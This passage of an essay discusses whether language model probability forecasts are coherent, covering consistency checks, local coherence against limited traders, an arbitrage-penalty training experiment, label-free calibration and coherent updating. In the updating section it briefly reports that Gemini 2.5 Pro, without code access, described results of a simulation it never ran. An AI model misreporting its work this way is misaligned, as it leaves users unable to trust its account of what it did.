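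The rates for separate chats probably make the problem look worse than it is. Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation, however small, and the models' answers contained some randomness. The questions in one pair also differ slightly in meaning. One asks whether courts will "block" certain voting rules, and the other asks whether they will "strike down" those rules. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen 2.5's answers of 70% and 60% are coherent.

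It is also unclear whether answers from separate chats should count as the credences of one reasoner. Two chats with the same model share no memory, like the married couple who disagree about rain. But a company that bets on the model's answers could lose money to anyone who gets conflicting answers from separate chats, so it has a reason to want the answers to agree. This fits Easwaran and Stern's view that the pressure to be coherent depends on shared goals and the ability to coordinate.

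Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the laws of probability but have no common representation to draw on across chats. But a single chat is an easy test, because a model that has already given 35% as an answer can subtract it from 100% to get a coherent second answer without any further reasoning about Taiwan.

### Does consistency track accuracy?

If coherent forecasts were reliably more accurate, we could evaluate forecasts about 2028 without waiting until then. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with ten checks. One requires the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, to equal the probability that both are true.

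They measured violations by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a market maker who adjusts prices as people trade. The bettor's profit from moving a price equals the resulting improvement in the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, the bettor moves both prices to 0.5 and gains ln(0.25 ÷ 0.24), or about 0.041, whether or not it rains. The guaranteed profit therefore equals the guaranteed gain in accuracy, by the logarithmic rule, from replacing the original forecasts with the coherent ones.

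Forecasters with more violations generally had worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.62 for questions from prediction markets and 0.49 for questions that the researchers generated from news articles. The check on conditional probabilities had the highest correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71. The simplest check, on a claim and its negation, had a correlation of 0.60 for the market questions but −0.36 for the news questions, where less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that better models may be better at both forecasting and staying consistent, so the correlations don't show that coherence makes forecasts more accurate.

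ArbitrageForecaster is a program built to test whether enforcing consistency would help. It takes a question, generates related ones and asks a model to forecast them all. It then replaces these forecasts with the coherent ones that the bettor would choose and returns the new forecast for the original question. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably more accurate, or more consistent on other checks.

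This is compatible with the accuracy theorem, which guarantees a better total score for the related questions but not a better score for each one. In the earlier example, if it rains, Ruth's total improves when she moves from credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.3 in no rain to 0.8 and 0.2. But her penalty for the forecast of rain rises from 0.01 to 0.04, and the whole improvement comes from her forecast of no rain. ArbitrageForecaster keeps only the forecast for the original question, so it can discard the forecast that improved.

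### Traders who bet on only a few propositions

Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can check every large set of credences for full coherence. Logical induction deals with this by limiting the traders' computing time. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, instead limits how many propositions a trader may bet on at once. A trader limited to two can bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two different wordings. A trader limited to three can also bet on "A", "B" and "A and B", or on three comparisons between mountains: that the first is higher than the second, that the second is higher than the third, and that the first is higher than the third.

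Credences are locally coherent if the credences in each permitted group of up to k propositions are coherent by themselves. This holds exactly when no trader limited to k propositions can make a guaranteed profit. The result follows from applying de Finetti's theorem to each group separately. For example, a trader who bets on three propositions can be sure of a profit only if the credences in those three are incoherent.

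Credences can be locally coherent without being fully coherent. The doctor, for example, is certain that every patient has at least two of three genes, but has a credence of only 0.6 in each. Any three of these four credences are compatible, so a trader limited to three propositions cannot exploit them, but one who can bet on all four can guarantee a profit of 0.04 per unit staked.

Local coherence is much easier to check. With 300 basic propositions, nobody could list every possible case, but there are only 4,455,100 groups of three, and each group has at most eight cases. For any fixed group size k, the work grows only as a power of the number of propositions.

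Dragonevskiy also proves that if someone's credences are not locally coherent, moving to the nearest locally coherent credences makes them more accurate in every possible case, improving their Brier score by at least the squared distance moved. The geometric argument for full coherence applies unchanged, because it requires only a convex set that contains every possible assignment of truth values, and the locally coherent credences form such a set.

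Suppose the doctor also has a credence of 0.6 that the patient *lacks* the first gene. A trader limited to two propositions can exploit this, since the credences in having and lacking the gene add up to 1.2. The nearest credences that are coherent in every group of up to three propositions replace both with 0.5 and leave the others unchanged. This improves the doctor's Brier score by 0.02 in every case, although the doctor's opinions about the three genes still conflict.

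Both foundations therefore support a norm that a bounded reasoner can follow, at least for logical relations it has already identified. The norm does not help with a remote digit of pi, where the difficulty is working out which digit the axioms imply.

Dragonevskiy proposes defining understanding as local coherence, so that a model understands some words to the extent that limited traders cannot exploit its answers about them. This seems too generous, because traders who bet on negations and paraphrases could not exploit a model that assigned probability 0.5 to every claim, even though it understood nothing.

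### Learning from authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy argues that one kind of incoherence comes from the goal of predicting text. Suppose a model learns from two authors who have written equal amounts. One always asserts a claim that the other always denies. The first writes formally 60% of the time and informally 40%, and the second does the reverse.

A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.6 in formal contexts and 0.4 in informal ones. A trader can sell a ticket on the claim at 0.60 in a formal context, buy one at 0.40 in an informal one, and keep 0.20 whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because these are already the best possible predictions of the text.

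Dragonevskiy defends calling the model incoherent, even though the style of a question is evidence about who is writing, because users choose the style freely and so it is not evidence about the claim. The accuracy standard supports this defense if we treat both numbers as credences in the claim. Their Brier scores add up to 0.52 whether the claim is true or false, while answering 0.5 both times gives a better total of 0.50.

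But as credences about *which words come next*, 0.6 and 0.4 are as accurate as possible. An accuracy argument therefore has to specify which propositions the credences are about, which is not obvious for a language model. The theorem also covers only text prediction. Companies usually train their models further to answer questions well, and the theorem doesn't show that the problem persists after this training.

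### Training against a trader

Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured local incoherence in four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). He planned to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 in every model, which it was. A later analysis of the same data found more incoherence between formats. When the models judged the same statements in Russian with "yes" or "no" and in English with "true" or "false", the average profit was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.06 for the largest. This resembles the effect of the two authors, but it could have other causes, such as a weaker command of one language.

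Dragonevskiy then trained some copies of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, only to answer factual questions. Other copies also received a penalty equal to the profit of the best trader limited to two propositions. On new questions, the median profit from trading on a claim and its negation was 0.331 for the first group and 0.003 for the second.

However, two of the four runs with the penalty collapsed, and these copies did no better than chance on simple questions, such as which of two things is larger given a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, one in which every credence was 0.5 and another in which the credences were extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth.

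The accuracy guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the nearest locally coherent credences. The penalty is zero for any credences the traders cannot exploit, including useless ones. Dragonevskiy therefore added a calibration term, a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known. Eight of the ten new runs met the standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. The table gives average results for new questions. "Profit" means guaranteed profit per unit staked.

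| Training | Median profit from negations | Mean profit between formats | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% |
| Facts and calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 | – |
| Facts, calibration and arbitrage | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% |

The calibration term alone reduced conflicts between claims and their negations, since it teaches the model to treat them as opposites, but it did not reduce conflicts between formats. This is a little surprising, because the truth is the same in both languages, so sufficiently accurate answers would also agree. In this experiment, the arbitrage penalty improved consistency in a way that training on known truths had not.

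The penalty applied only to pairs of propositions, but it also reduced conflicts within some groups of three. For chains of comparisons, the average profit was 0.0036 before training, 0.020 after training on facts alone and 0.0015 after the full training. Dragonevskiy's theory had predicted no such transfer.

A method that takes less computation is to replace the model's answers with the nearest coherent ones, without changing the model itself. Applied to the untrained model, this raised the share of correct answers from 53% to 61% for claims and their negations, but lowered it from 50% to 47% for paraphrases. Again, this is consistent with the accuracy theorem. Suppose a claim is true, and a model gives it 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another. The method changes both to 0.45, which lowers the total Brier score from 0.625 to 0.605. But if we count any credence above 0.5 as a "yes", the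 model had one correct answer before the change and has none after it. The Brier score averages performance across all possible decision thresholds, so it can improve even when performance gets worse at the threshold actually used.

The low incoherence of the largest Qwen model, which has 7 billion parameters, partly reflected overconfidence. Even before Dragonevskiy trained it, the model gave credences near 0 or 1 to almost everything. A model that gives 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation is coherent whether or not the claim is true, so its low incoherence score is weak evidence that its beliefs are good. By contrast, SmolLM3, from a different family, was much more confident about real things than about fictional ones, as it should be.

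The training was also less stable at this size. It eliminated the conflicts between claims and their negations, but one of four runs collapsed on factual questions. None of four further runs with a weaker arbitrage penalty or a stronger calibration term collapsed, which is encouraging, but four runs are too few to show that these changes solve the problem. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

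These experiments pose a problem for the view that avoiding Dutch books is enough for good beliefs. Without the calibration term, half of the runs that combined factual training with the arbitrage penalty produced models that were safe from the traders but no longer tracked the truth. The accuracy foundation explains why this is a failure better than the pragmatic one does, and it also suggested the remedy.

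### What incoherence reveals about calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.8 come true. Checking this normally requires labels, which are the correct answers. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, asks what we can learn about calibration without them.

Suppose a model answers "Is it A?" and "Is it not A?" with probabilities for thousands of cases, and its probabilities average 0.6 for each question. The true frequencies must add up to 1, so the two averages are wrong by at least 0.2 in total. Without labels, we can tell that the model is miscalibrated, but not which set of answers is wrong.

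The method can reveal errors but can't show that a model is well calibrated. A model whose answers are always coherent gets a result of zero, however badly calibrated it is.

Incoherence doesn't always imply miscalibration either. Suppose A is false in half of the cases and true in the other half, and a model gives A and not-A credences of 0 and 0.5 when A is false, and 1 and 0.5 when A is true. The model is calibrated, because claims with a credence of 0 are never true, claims with a credence of 1 always are, and claims with a credence of 0.5 are true half of the time. But each pair of credences adds up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. Moving to the nearest coherent pair would lower the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.125 in every case, so the accuracy argument against incoherence still applies to this model even though it is calibrated.

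Reporting the average distance from coherence as a calibration error can therefore overstate what an audit has shown. In one of Kato's examples, that distance is 3/16, but the answers prove a calibration error of only 1/16 when we judge each answer by its own value.

Kato tested four classifiers, including a small language model, on news articles and encyclopedia entries. All seven main tests showed some miscalibration. Without using the correct labels, Kato proved minimum values for the average gap between the stated probabilities and the true frequencies, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194 across the tests. Estimates that used the labels were higher in every case, and the proven minimums were between about half and nine tenths of those estimates.

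### Updating, and losses without a bookmaker

The tests described so far compare answers given at one time, but Filbry and colleagues also tested how models update, using a game in which experiments help to identify a fictional protein. After one result, the correct probabilities for the two remaining candidates were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 when it had to answer immediately, and the correct values when it could reason first.

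In a harder version, no simple formula gives the answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't run code, it described the results of a simulation it had never run. When it could, it wrote and ran a simulation, and its probabilities were within 0.015 of the correct ones. These models departed from Bayesian updating largely because of too little computation.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) develops a test of updating that needs no correct answers. The test uses a model's own predictions to generate possible future data, updates the model on each possibility, and compares the average of the new predictions with the current one. A bookie can exploit any gap between the two, just as a bookie could exploit the person who expected their own credence to rise. If the gap is D, the bookie's largest guaranteed profit is D ÷ (1 + D) of the model's wealth,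 or about 9% for a gap of 0.1.

Reason and colleagues applied the test to statistical predictors rather than chatbots. They also studied how to choose which data to collect next, a decision that involves no betting. Two standard formulas measure how much a new piece of data should reduce uncertainty. One starts from the model's current prediction, and the other from the average of its later predictions. The two formulas always agree for a coherent model. For eight approximate models, they chose different data in 26% to 80% of decisions, and the first formula led to worse predictions on average. In one simple regression model, the first formula did worse than choosing data at random, while the second did almost as well as exact Bayesian updating.

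This is better evidence for the pragmatic foundation than any hypothetical bookmaker, because the incoherence led to worse decisions in a task that people use such models for. But the degree of incoherence did not predict how much a disagreement between the formulas would worsen decisions. That depended mainly on how accurate the model was to begin with. A more accurate model can also update less coherently. TabPFN, a model for data in tables, made the best predictions on seven of eight data sets, but on all five classification tasks it was at least about ten times as incoherent as a standard approximation that was usually less accurate.
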